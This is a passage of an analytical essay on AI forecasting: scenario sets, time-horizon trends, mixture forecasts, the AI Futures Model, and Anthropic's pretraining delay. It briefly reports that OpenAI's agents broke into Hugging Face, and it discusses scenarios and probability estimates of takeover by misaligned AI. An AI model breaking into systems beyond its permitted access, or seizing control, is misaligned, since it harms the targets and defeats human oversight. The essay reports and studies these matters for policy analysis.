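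This describes undated promises well, but not the forecasts that critics of linear framing usually have in mind. Anyone can check a time-horizon forecast made six months ahead, and the AI Futures Project has publicly graded its own predictions for 2025. If the danger is promises that nobody can test, a dated forecast of a single trajectory is one of the better remedies.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster technological progress; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harms to marginalised people. The comparison covers what each text says about the future, the social order, the role of science and how much control people have. Oldenburg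 and Papyshev argue that all three camps treat AI's course as predetermined, and that this narrows the policies that seem possible.

Their own readings only partly support this. They report that MIRI calls for an international halt or strict limits, symbolised by an "off switch", and that DAIR thinks communities can reshape or reject AI. Both texts therefore leave room for choice, and DAIR's also for a different route. A study they cite gives better support. Bareis and Katzenbach read AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this produces lock-in, because investments must then produce returns and promises must be kept.

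Close reading can show what a text assumes and leaves out, and whether writers with different interests share the same assumptions, but not whether readers accepted those assumptions, whether anyone moved money because of them, or what would have happened otherwise. Barkett says that his method doesn't cover how audiences respond. Promoters of technologies that failed may also have written in the same way, in which case the rhetoric doesn't explain why AI attracted so much support. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar promises about successful and unsuccessful technologies, then trace whether funders cited those promises when making decisions.

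### Warnings that are meant to fail

Many AI forecasters would object that they publish to prevent what they describe. *AI 2027*, for example, describes an AI killing everyone in 2030. If governments avoided that outcome because of the scenario, it would have served its purpose even though its prediction was wrong. On this view, a single vivid story widens people's choices because it shows them a danger while they can still avoid it.

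Warnings that lead people to prevent the harm they predict are hard to credit properly. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the experts had exaggerated, partly because some countries that did much less also had few problems. An AI warning that worked would lead to the same disagreement.

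A warning can also backfire. A story in which the leading country gains overwhelming power may persuade one official to negotiate a slowdown and another to make sure their country gets there first. Investors may hear mainly that the technology will be powerful and arrive soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its plan to delay a model for safety reasons made headlines. The post admits that this is weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway, but a company can still warn about its product without putting investors off.

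### What happened after *AI 2027*

Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and Semafor's *View* says it drew attention in technology and political circles around the world. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. None of this shows that the scenario changed a government decision. Vance could have disagreed with it, or concluded that America should go faster.

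The surge of political interest in summer 2026 had other causes. Guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed why the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents caught the public's attention when years of talk about extinction had not. One guest, the writer Jasmine Sun, thought that worries about AI safety had merged with existing anger about data centres. Kokotajlo and other forecasters did then reach very large audiences, including through Joe Rogan's podcast. Their earlier work may have mattered most because it gave people a ready explanation once something alarming happened.

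Lifland describes a clearer effect on talent, saying that many people are entering AI safety because of *AI 2027*, probably with a more definite idea of the threat than they would otherwise have had. This is the mechanism that sociologists describe, but here the forecast draws people into work meant to prevent its worst ending. Although the single story attracted a lot of attention, it did little to produce a plural debate. Lifland was disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios, which the team had hoped to encourage.

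After *AI 2027*, its authors moved from predicting to recommending. While writing it, they tried to produce an ending in which humanity had enough time to make AI safe, but they couldn't make the necessary international politics believable. A scenario based on how its authors expect governments to behave will leave out good outcomes that depend on governments behaving better. In their next scenario, *AI 2040*, they therefore wrote in the behaviour they hoped for. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped others would turn it into something more inspiring. By December 2026 the group was recommending a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

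A forecaster who wants a pause has a reason to publish early dates, because they make a pause seem more urgent. The AI Futures Project's record is somewhat reassuring, since in 2025 the group moved its median forecasts to later dates and was ridiculed for it. Readers can also check the group's model and near-term predictions without trusting its motives.

### What six weeks are worth

When people forecast AI as movement towards a date, they tend to judge policies by how far they move that date. For example, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage in building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic did this to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that thieves would need to copy it. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new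 frontier model to research further capabilities, and Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

The next day, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thought this figure was slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

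| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
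| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The superintelligence rows come from Gould and Bostock, and the rest come from Lifland. The two sets agree fairly well, but they share a model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The waiting-period figures assume that companies observe the wait throughout the takeoff.

A six-week delay sets research back by only a few days because Anthropic's staff can go on testing ideas with the models they already have. As a simplified example, if the delayed model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would lose about 2.5 days of progress. A waiting period has a much larger effect because it applies again to every new model, including the later ones that would speed up research the most.

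Estimating how much a pause would delay dangerous AI is useful because a reader of the headlines could easily have assumed that six weeks of delay meant six more weeks to prepare. Such estimates also let readers compare very different policies in the same unit. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he was describing its effect on Anthropic. A company with a three-month lead could lose half of that lead with customers by releasing its next model six weeks late, even if the date of dangerous AI hardly moves.

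A shift in dates is a seriously flawed measure of safety. A discovery that made superintelligence completely safe would not change the date it arrives, while a six-week power cut at every data centre would delay it without making any system safer. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from improving models to projects such as alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company says it fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If these changes make the model harder to steal or less likely to misbehave, they reduce the risk whenever it arrives. Lifland offers the two to three days only as a measure of capabilities delay, and he sees a separate benefit in practising the 14-day wait.

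Officials would badly undervalue some proposals if they judged them by dates alone. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that if pacing becomes necessary, governments should encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. That would change what companies work on as well as how fast they go, but a curve of general capability would show only the slowdown.

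The effect on rivals is missing too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely and learn from it. If American companies released models later, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Other companies might also copy Anthropic's precautions, or take the chance to overtake it.

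Outsiders can't verify that the delay is six weeks because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The delay is probably real, since the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's account of its own plans to know how long the delay is.

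How much these omissions matter depends on how long it would take to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. If he is right, a few weeks of well-directed work could matter far more than the shift in dates suggests. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. On that view, six weeks of better security and alignment work would be welcome but far too little, whether measured by the length of the delay or by the work done.

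## Presenting several futures as scenarios

A written scenario can cover developments that shifting a forecast's dates leaves out, such as better security and rivals' reactions. A set of scenarios can show these turning out in different ways. What readers learn depends on which differences the writers chose to include.

### Building a set

Researchers usually start by choosing the most important uncertainties and listing the states each could take. They discard combinations that make no sense, write a story for each remaining combination, and name early signs that would show which story is unfolding. The European think tank Centre for Future Generations has described most of this process in unusual detail for a set of AI scenarios with a content cutoff of April 2025.

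The centre began with 25 uncertainties and kept nine that were important and as independent of each other as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. It then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. A "clear front-runner" exists if one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest, and "automated AI R&D" means AI agents could speed up the whole research process at least threefold.

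Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers, far too many to write up. The centre gives four examples of combinations it discarded:

- an arms race between governments without automated AI research, because AI would probably not become a national security priority;
- a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China, unless a treaty coordinates development;
- unsolved alignment (no reliable way to make AI share its developer's goals) without automated AI research, because weaker AI makes the problem less critical;
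- powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers, even though its absence is plausible.

If we apply these four as strict rules, 210 combinations remain. The questions about research, arms races and alignment have 5 permitted sets of answers out of 8. Those about front-runners, the American lead and a treaty have 7 out of 8, and those about open models and misuse have 3 out of 4. The rules don't restrict the ninth question, about useful agents, so it has 2 possible answers, and 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

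AI research stays unautomated in half of the original 512 combinations but in only 42 (20%) of the 210 that remained. That drop reflects which details the centre thought worth distinguishing and isn't evidence of how likely automation is. Readers therefore can't estimate a future's probability by counting the scenarios that include it.

The centre grouped the remaining combinations by judgement into about ten stories and consulted 20 experts with no direct ties to the AI industry. Its first draft assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. After feedback, the centre added a second ending in which the rivalry continues without open conflict.

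The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces its finished set of scenarios with only two variables, the speed of progress and the concentration of development, and shows how they combine in a small grid. The stories and early signs here are invented.

| | One actor dominates | Several actors compete |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | One laboratory automates its research and pulls away. Early sign: its lead grows to more than a year. | Laboratories in several countries automate research at about the same time. Early sign: rivals match each advance within months. |
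| Gradual progress | Most businesses come to depend on one company's assistants. Early sign: customers find it hard to switch. | Cheap, specialised models spread widely. Early sign: a much larger training run brings only a modest improvement. |

The centre has five scenarios, so these two variables don't distinguish them all. Each scenario has two endings. In Plateau, progress slows and investors lose interest, until a fictional company bets on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and AI spreads as a cheap, ordinary tool. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model's weights, and hackers remove the safeguards and launch a wave of automated attacks.

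It can be hard to tell early on which scenario is unfolding. The centre assumes that the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in its fastest scenario, so after one year the runs would differ by a factor of only 1.4. Its Diplomacy and Arms Race scenarios both start at 3.25-fold a year, so at first only political events could distinguish them.

GO-Science used a similar method for its original scenarios. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations, a consistency check left 13, and experts voted for the final five. Two scenarios in the 2026 update, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have the same low score for capability, so a capability curve would look the same in both. But in Slow Burn defences generally keep pace with attackers, while in Open Frontier freely available models nearly catch up with closed ones and attackers usually stay ahead.

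### The OECD's four speeds

Hobbs and colleagues took a simpler approach for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In their four scenarios for 2030, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it stalls, AI still needs detailed prompting and review. If it slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, though robots mostly still lag behind.

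The study rates AI from 1 to 5 on nine indicators, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024, AI scored 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory (a single indicator). It scored 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (monitoring its own reasoning), physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. If progress stalls, these scores stay the same. If progress slows, language rises to 4, social interaction, problem solving and metacognition rise to 3, and the other five don't change.

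The four main scenarios assume these abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Hobbs and colleagues therefore add two variants to each. In one variant of the slow scenario, called Simple Robots, better robotics raises physical manipulation and robotic intelligence from 2 to 3. In a variant of the stalled scenario, AI gets better at problem solving but remains a narrow tool.

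Part of the study, which used information up to October 2025, is already out of date. In the stalled scenario, AI in 2030 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take people four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed that level in February 2026, the month the study came out. In the slow scenario, the figure is two days. The best models reached a working week in November, which is longer than two days if a day means eight hours and slightly shorter if it means 24. A plateau at the 2025 level is no longer possible in software, though software is only one area of AI capability. In GO-Science's slowest scenarios, published in June 2026, progress slows only after 2028.

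### One story with branches

*AI 2027* has much less variety, because its two endings split only after a long shared storyline. A reader can compare the endings but can't see what would have happened if progress had stalled two years earlier.

Supporters of detailed scenarios say the detail requires critics to identify which step they find implausible. Sceptics reply, as Sarma and colleagues note, that a scenario can be implausible even when each of its steps is plausible.

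*AI 2040: Plan A* uses the same kind of detailed story to recommend a policy. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI fall apart when someone works through them year by year, so his group tried this on its own. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the candidates debate five plans:

- Plan D is to race at full speed, which the group treats as the default.
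- Plan C is to slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China.
- Plan B is to slow down and also hold China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes.
- Plan A is a deal with China to develop AI more slowly, with inspections to check that both sides comply.
- Plan S is to shut frontier development down.

Kokotajlo said the group had arranged the scenarios basically by speed, but Plan A also changes how people develop AI. Companies would have to publish nearly all their research, which would help others catch up and leave power less concentrated. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business executives, regulators would also steer progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms. They could switch off a data centre in an emergency, but they couldn't recall a leaked algorithm.

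The five plans don't cover every possibility. Kokotajlo pointed out that the United States could slow down alone and hope China follows. He also partly regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China, because he now thinks serious domestic regulation would make a deal more likely.

The table compares the four works by which kinds of linearity they escape.

| Work | Single scale | Single curve | Single route | Single headline |
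|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD study | Escapes: nine indicators | Escapes: four speeds | Mostly keeps: the main scenarios differ in pace | Escapes: no preferred scenario |
| Centre for Future Generations | Partly escapes: separate questions about agents, research and safety | Escapes: five scenarios | Partly escapes: control, openness and cooperation vary | Escapes: ten endings |
| *AI 2027* | Mostly keeps: the story centres on the speed of AI research | Mostly keeps: one course until a late fork | Partly escapes: one ending switches to a safer design | Keeps: a year in the title |
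| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Mostly keeps: plans differ mainly in the pace towards superintelligence | Escapes: five plans at different speeds | Partly escapes: Plan A changes research methods and who has access | Keeps: a year and one recommended plan |

The assumption that AI development follows a single route is the hardest to avoid. Narrow AI appears in the OECD's variants and the centre's Plateau scenario only because developers fail to build anything more general, whereas in the Tool AI scenario they choose to build it.

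### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The OECD study, the centre and GO-Science give no likelihoods for their scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues think the future of AI is too uncertain, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. The centre considered giving likelihoods but left them out because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions that could lead to it. GO-Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and calculating probabilities doesn't help.

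GO-Science's scenarios would also be awkward to assign probabilities to. They overlap, and GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of each, so 100% can't be divided among them. They also leave out anything the British government might do, so a probability would describe a world in which ministers didn't act on the scenarios, even though GO-Science published them to influence policy.

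The main argument for attaching probabilities to scenarios is that officials can't avoid weighing them against each other. A department that spends most of its budget preparing for slow progress is betting on slow progress, whether or not anyone writes down the odds. Calling four scenarios "plausible" gives it little help, because one might have a 50% chance and another 2%. If experts don't provide probabilities, officials who know less will rely on their own estimates.

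Probabilities can also make it easier to dismiss a warning. Kokotajlo told Lawfare about a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the officer playing the Americans placed his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know about the attack, but the Americans did know. If asked how likely this outcome was, the planners would presumably have given a probability close to zero. They needed to ask what would happen if their main assumption was wrong. On the other hand, a written estimate might have led someone to ask why they were so sure.

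### The high-emissions pathway

Climate research shows what can happen when experts publish scenarios without probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC released 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policy analysts would have to guess the odds themselves. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, so nobody can estimate their probability as they could for a repeated experiment.

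Around 2011, researchers published a new set of four pathways, again without likelihoods. The highest, RCP8.5, would bring nearly 5°C of warming by 2100 and generally required about a fivefold increase in coal use. Many scientists and journalists nevertheless called it "business as usual", which made an extreme future sound like the expected one. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this label in *Nature* and estimated that policies at the time would lead to about 3°C of warming.

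Other researchers defended the pathway that year, noting that total emissions since 2005 had matched it to within about 1%. This match was a good reason to use the pathway for studying the recent past, but several pathways can fit the same past and then diverge. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, given recent changes in the energy sector.

Schneider was right that readers would fill the gap, and in this case they inferred a probability from a label. But experts might also have given RCP8.5 too high a probability in 2011, when China's coal use had been rising fast and solar power was still expensive. The advantage of a number is that they could have lowered it as solar power became cheaper. The pathway also had legitimate uses that required no probability, since strong warming makes some effects easier to detect in a climate model. The problem was using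 it to describe what would happen without further action.

The OECD's labels carry a similar risk in the opposite direction. "Progress Continues" sounds like business as usual, and in that scenario AI can do many month-long tasks by 2030. But if METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from a working week to a working month by the middle of 2027. Progress on software tasks would then have to slow sharply to fit "Progress Continues". AI may take much longer to manage month-long professional work of other kinds, so the label could still prove accurate for the economy as a whole. But an official who reads it as an extension of the current software trend will expect too little progress.

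AI forecasters can avoid part of the dispute by separating how likely a choice is from what would follow it. *AI 2040* estimates both. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that its authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance. Hamamoto gives 3–15% for Plan A and 25–50% for Plan D. These figures are useful to an investor or a foreign government, but a president deciding whether to adopt Plan A doesn't need a forecast of that decision.

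The president needs to know what each plan would lead to. Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland gives humanity a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A, and 25% under Plan D. The contributors' estimates range from 70% to 81% for Plan A and from 10% to 55% for Plan D. They disagree widely about the danger of racing, yet even the highest estimate for Plan D is below the lowest for Plan A. They all helped write the plan they favor, so their agreement is weak evidence that it would work, but it does show that their disagreement about racing doesn't change their recommendation.

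Explicit probabilities also let forecasters respond to news without rewriting their scenarios. According to Lawfare's interviewer, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D from 30% to 20% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The OECD's scenarios offer no comparable way to show that stalling has become less likely.

### Settling on the middle

When scenarios run from slow to fast, readers may treat the middle one as the forecast and the others as its margin of error. In experiments with forecast charts, many people averaged the lines by eye. Readers of written scenarios may do something similar, though the experiments didn't test this.

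The middle of a range of scenarios is a poor guide because it depends on where the writers put the extremes. In the OECD's slowest scenario, AI stays at its 2025 level, while in GO-Science's slowest it still improves for years. A reader who chose the middle of each range would expect less from AI after reading the OECD's set, even if the two teams disagreed only about which extremes to include.

An even number of scenarios leaves no middle one to choose, but readers of the OECD's four can still settle between "slows" and "continues". Varying something besides speed works better. GO-Science has two scenarios at its middle level of capability. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large share of office workers. Readers who assume middling progress still have to prepare for both. However, a set like this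 is harder to remember and to summarise in a briefing.

### Whether many scenarios leave officials without direction

Officials may reasonably complain that they can't decide what to do now from five futures alone, so GO-Science suggests stress-testing. An official takes a proposed policy, asks how it would perform in each future, and changes it where it fails. The example below compares three versions of a retraining programme, using invented costs that include any harm from unemployment.

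| Programme | Cost if progress is slow | Cost if progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Small, but easy to expand | 10 | 30 |
| Large from the start | 40 | 20 |

The small programme is never the best option, but it is never more than 10 points worse than the best one. Having no programme could be 80 points worse, and the large programme could be 40 points worse. An official who wants to avoid a serious mistake can therefore choose the small programme without knowing how likely each scenario is.

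A rough probability still helps. The small programme has the lowest expected cost if the chance of fast progress is between 12.5% and 75%. Forecasters who put that chance at 30% and 60% can therefore recommend the same policy, while one who puts it at 5% should recommend no programme. Officials often need to know only which side of a threshold the probability is on, which is much easier to judge than the exact figure.

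Stress-testing works less well when the options are incompatible. A government can't both race China to superintelligence and agree with China not to build it yet, and neither policy has a small, expandable version that will perform well in every future. Officials can also use a varied set of scenarios to justify a policy they already wanted, by picking the scenario in which it succeeds. They can guard against this by choosing the scenarios and the measure of success before they test the policy.

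A recommended scenario like Plan A gives clearer direction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, presents it as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals. But readers may lose track of which events the authors expect and which they only hope for, an objection that thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists. The authors distinguish between the policy, which they recommend, and its effects, which they predict. But the story presents both as events in the same future, so a reader has to remember that the American president's decision to seek a deal is an assumption, while the economic growth that follows is a forecast.

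## Presenting several futures with probabilities and capability profiles

A set of scenarios becomes a forecast once someone attaches a probability and a range of dates to each. Forecasters call the combined result a mixture.

### Mixture forecasts

In a mixture, the chance that a milestone arrives at time t is

p(t) = Σ wₖ × pₖ(t)

Each k is a distinct kind of future, wₖ is its probability, and pₖ(t) is the chance of arrival at time t if that future occurs. The values of wₖ add up to 1.

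Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that present methods are good enough, in which case the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. Otherwise researchers need a new idea first, and it is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2040 to the end of 2059. Each of the four early years then has a 15% chance, each of the 20 later years has a 2% chance, and the nine years in between have none. The average date is the start of 2029 in the first future and the start of 2050 in the second, so the overall mean is

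0.6 × 2029 + 0.4 × 2050 = 2037.4

That is about May 2037, a year in which the forecaster thinks the milestone can't arrive. The median, around the end of April 2030, is a possible date, but a reader who saw only the median wouldn't guess that the milestone had a 40% chance of arriving in 2040 or later.

The median can also jump. If 2028 ends without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the weight of the early future falls from 60% to 43%, because half of its date range has passed, and the median moves to mid-2042. A newspaper could report a twelve-year delay even though the only change was that two years had passed. Publishing the weights and date ranges would avoid this.

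News about the technology also changes the weights. An observation that is twice as likely in the early future as in the late one would raise the early future's original weight from 60% to 75%, since 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75. But a future that the forecaster left out has a weight of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. It is therefore sensible to reserve a few percentage points for "something else" and spread them over a long period.

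Scott Alexander comes close to a mixture in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The early dates come from extending trends such as METR's, and AI that speeds up its own development could bring them closer. Later dates allow for a shortage of computing power from about 2028, or for AI that can't learn on the job. Dates after 2045 mostly cover the possibility that he is wrong about everything. But he doesn't give each reason its own weight, so a reader couldn't work out how far to move his forecast if the shortage didn't happen.

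### How the AI Futures Model works

A forecaster can also get a distribution by simulating AI development many times. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the model behind the group's dates, which works roughly as follows:

1. The forecaster enters projections of the leading AI company's computing power and research staff.
2. The model combines computing power with improvements in software to get "effective compute", its measure of overall progress.
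3. It extends METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. This sets the effective compute at which AI can do all of the company's coding.
4. Before that point, AI does a growing share of the coding, which speeds up experiments. Better software results, which raises effective compute further, though good ideas become harder to find.
5. Once AI does all the coding, progress depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model records when AI matches the best human researcher, and later when it becomes superintelligent.

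Only some of the model's parameters come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses, so the forecaster enters a range for each parameter. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from each range, simulates the whole history, and records the milestone dates. It then repeats the process with new values, and the distribution of dates across the runs is the forecast.

The runs can contain quite different futures. The group looked at what would happen after AI had taken over all the research if only its research taste improved. With Eli Lifland's settings from December 2025, each doubling of AI's boost to research took 20% longer than the last in the median case, so progress slowed, but in 38% of runs the doublings got faster and progress accelerated. Fast takeoffs were also more common when a superhuman coder arrived early. The acceleration was at least as strong as in the group's older *AI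 2027* model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of runs where the coder arrived in 2027. A chart of arrival dates alone would not show this link, which matters to anyone planning for an early arrival.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo each adjusted the model's results before publishing their forecasts. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but gave more probability to both very early and very late dates.

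### Why a median run can give the wrong median

Running a model with several parameters once, with each set to its median, can give a badly wrong central date. Suppose AI has to pass through two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so the single run gives a total of four. If the stages are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, and their median is ten. The median is this high because there is a five-in-nine chance that at least one stage takes nine years, even though either stage alone will probably be quick.

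The gap depends on how the parameters are related. If both stages always take the same amount of time, the possible totals are 2, 4 and 18 years, and the median is again 4. The AI Futures Model links some of its parameters this way, such as those for how quickly coding and research taste improve. The gap can also reverse if surprises tend to save time.

The gap isn't always large. One of the simpler forecasts that Lifland and colleagues made in November 2026 extends the recent growth in AI's research taste. It puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. But a reader can't tell the size of the gap from a single run, so forecasters should label median-parameter dates clearly, especially since newspapers confused one with an author's median in January 2026.

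### More methods inside the same model

The original model relied heavily on time horizons, although nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive: coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers) and the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. The forecaster guesses the company's revenue when it reaches the Automated Coder milestone, and the model converts that figure into a capability level. Each author then weights the three methods, and the model combines the results as a mixture.

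This makes the forecast more plural in its inputs than in its structure. The weights represent trust in three methods, whereas in the earlier example they were the probabilities of two different futures. All three methods estimate the effective compute at which AI can take over coding, and they share the rest of the model. Every run uses the same scale of progress and follows the same route, from coding to research taste to superintelligence, and none includes a government slowdown.

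The group has mentioned two ideas that would change the structure. Kokotajlo asked in 2025 whether to give new AI paradigms some chance each year of changing the slope of the trend. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster in the group, suggested that poor alignment or judgement could become the main limit on automated coding, which would slow the growth of uplift. Each could be a separate component with its own weight and early signs.

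Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. The methods use different data, so their agreement is some evidence for those dates. But he chose the parameters for all of them, and they share projections of computing power. The group admits it may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views, and Lifland saw the results of a simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift settings.

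The uplift figure is also very uncertain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, but others at METR disagree.

The three authors used the same model, but their final forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* differed a lot. The table gives the dates by which each thought the Automated Coder had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

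| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo nearly agreed about the earliest plausible dates but differed by 40 years about the latest. Someone who trusted all three equally could average their probabilities for a given date. Lifland gave a 50% chance that the milestone would be reached by January 2030, Halstead 60% and Kokotajlo a little under 90%, so the average was about two in three.

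### Broad distributions

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should adopt a wide distribution instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed people disagree so much, he argues, that a narrow range would give many of them almost no chance of being right, and many of them have wide distributions themselves. His own distribution for AI powerful enough to transform the world has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He thinks it would be reasonable to mix the distributions that Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave in 2023.

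Kokotajlo's distribution at the time Ord wrote illustrates the second reason. It peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, with a median of 2030 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. Ord divided the probability among American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later ones. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

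The argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the people who disagree being about equally likely to be right. Those who expected slow progress have a poor recent record, which justifies moving some probability to earlier dates, but that record is too short to justify discarding the later ones.

A practical objection is that a broad forecast can discourage action. Ord imagines a policymaker who takes Kokotajlo's forecast to mean that Kokotajlo has no idea when AI will arrive, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Someone who hears that may decide to wait or pick whichever date suits an existing policy. Ord anticipates both reactions and compares the second to that of a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also points out that the uncertainty probably won't clear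 up until it is too late to prepare well.

That is a good account of what officials should do, but it isn't evidence that they will do it. In the transport workshops, experts who saw several futures didn't become less confident in their judgements, but they had a whole day to discuss those futures. Nobody has tested how ministers react to a chart that runs from next year to the next century.

Knowing that a distribution is broad also leaves many decisions open. Ord considers writing a book that would take five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving sooner, so he thinks the project keeps 80% of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the milestone would more likely than not arrive before the book had any effect, and the project would keep less than half of its expected value. Both distributions are broad, so the writer needs to know how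 much probability falls within the five years, just as an official with a deadline needs to know how much falls before it.

A forecaster can be uncertain and still call for urgent action. thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case no such system arrives by the end of 2027.

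Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that, even after METR's report on Anthropic, most people in that community still thought extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Outsiders have a reason to keep a wider range of forecasts because they can't see the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the report.

### Forecasting a capability profile

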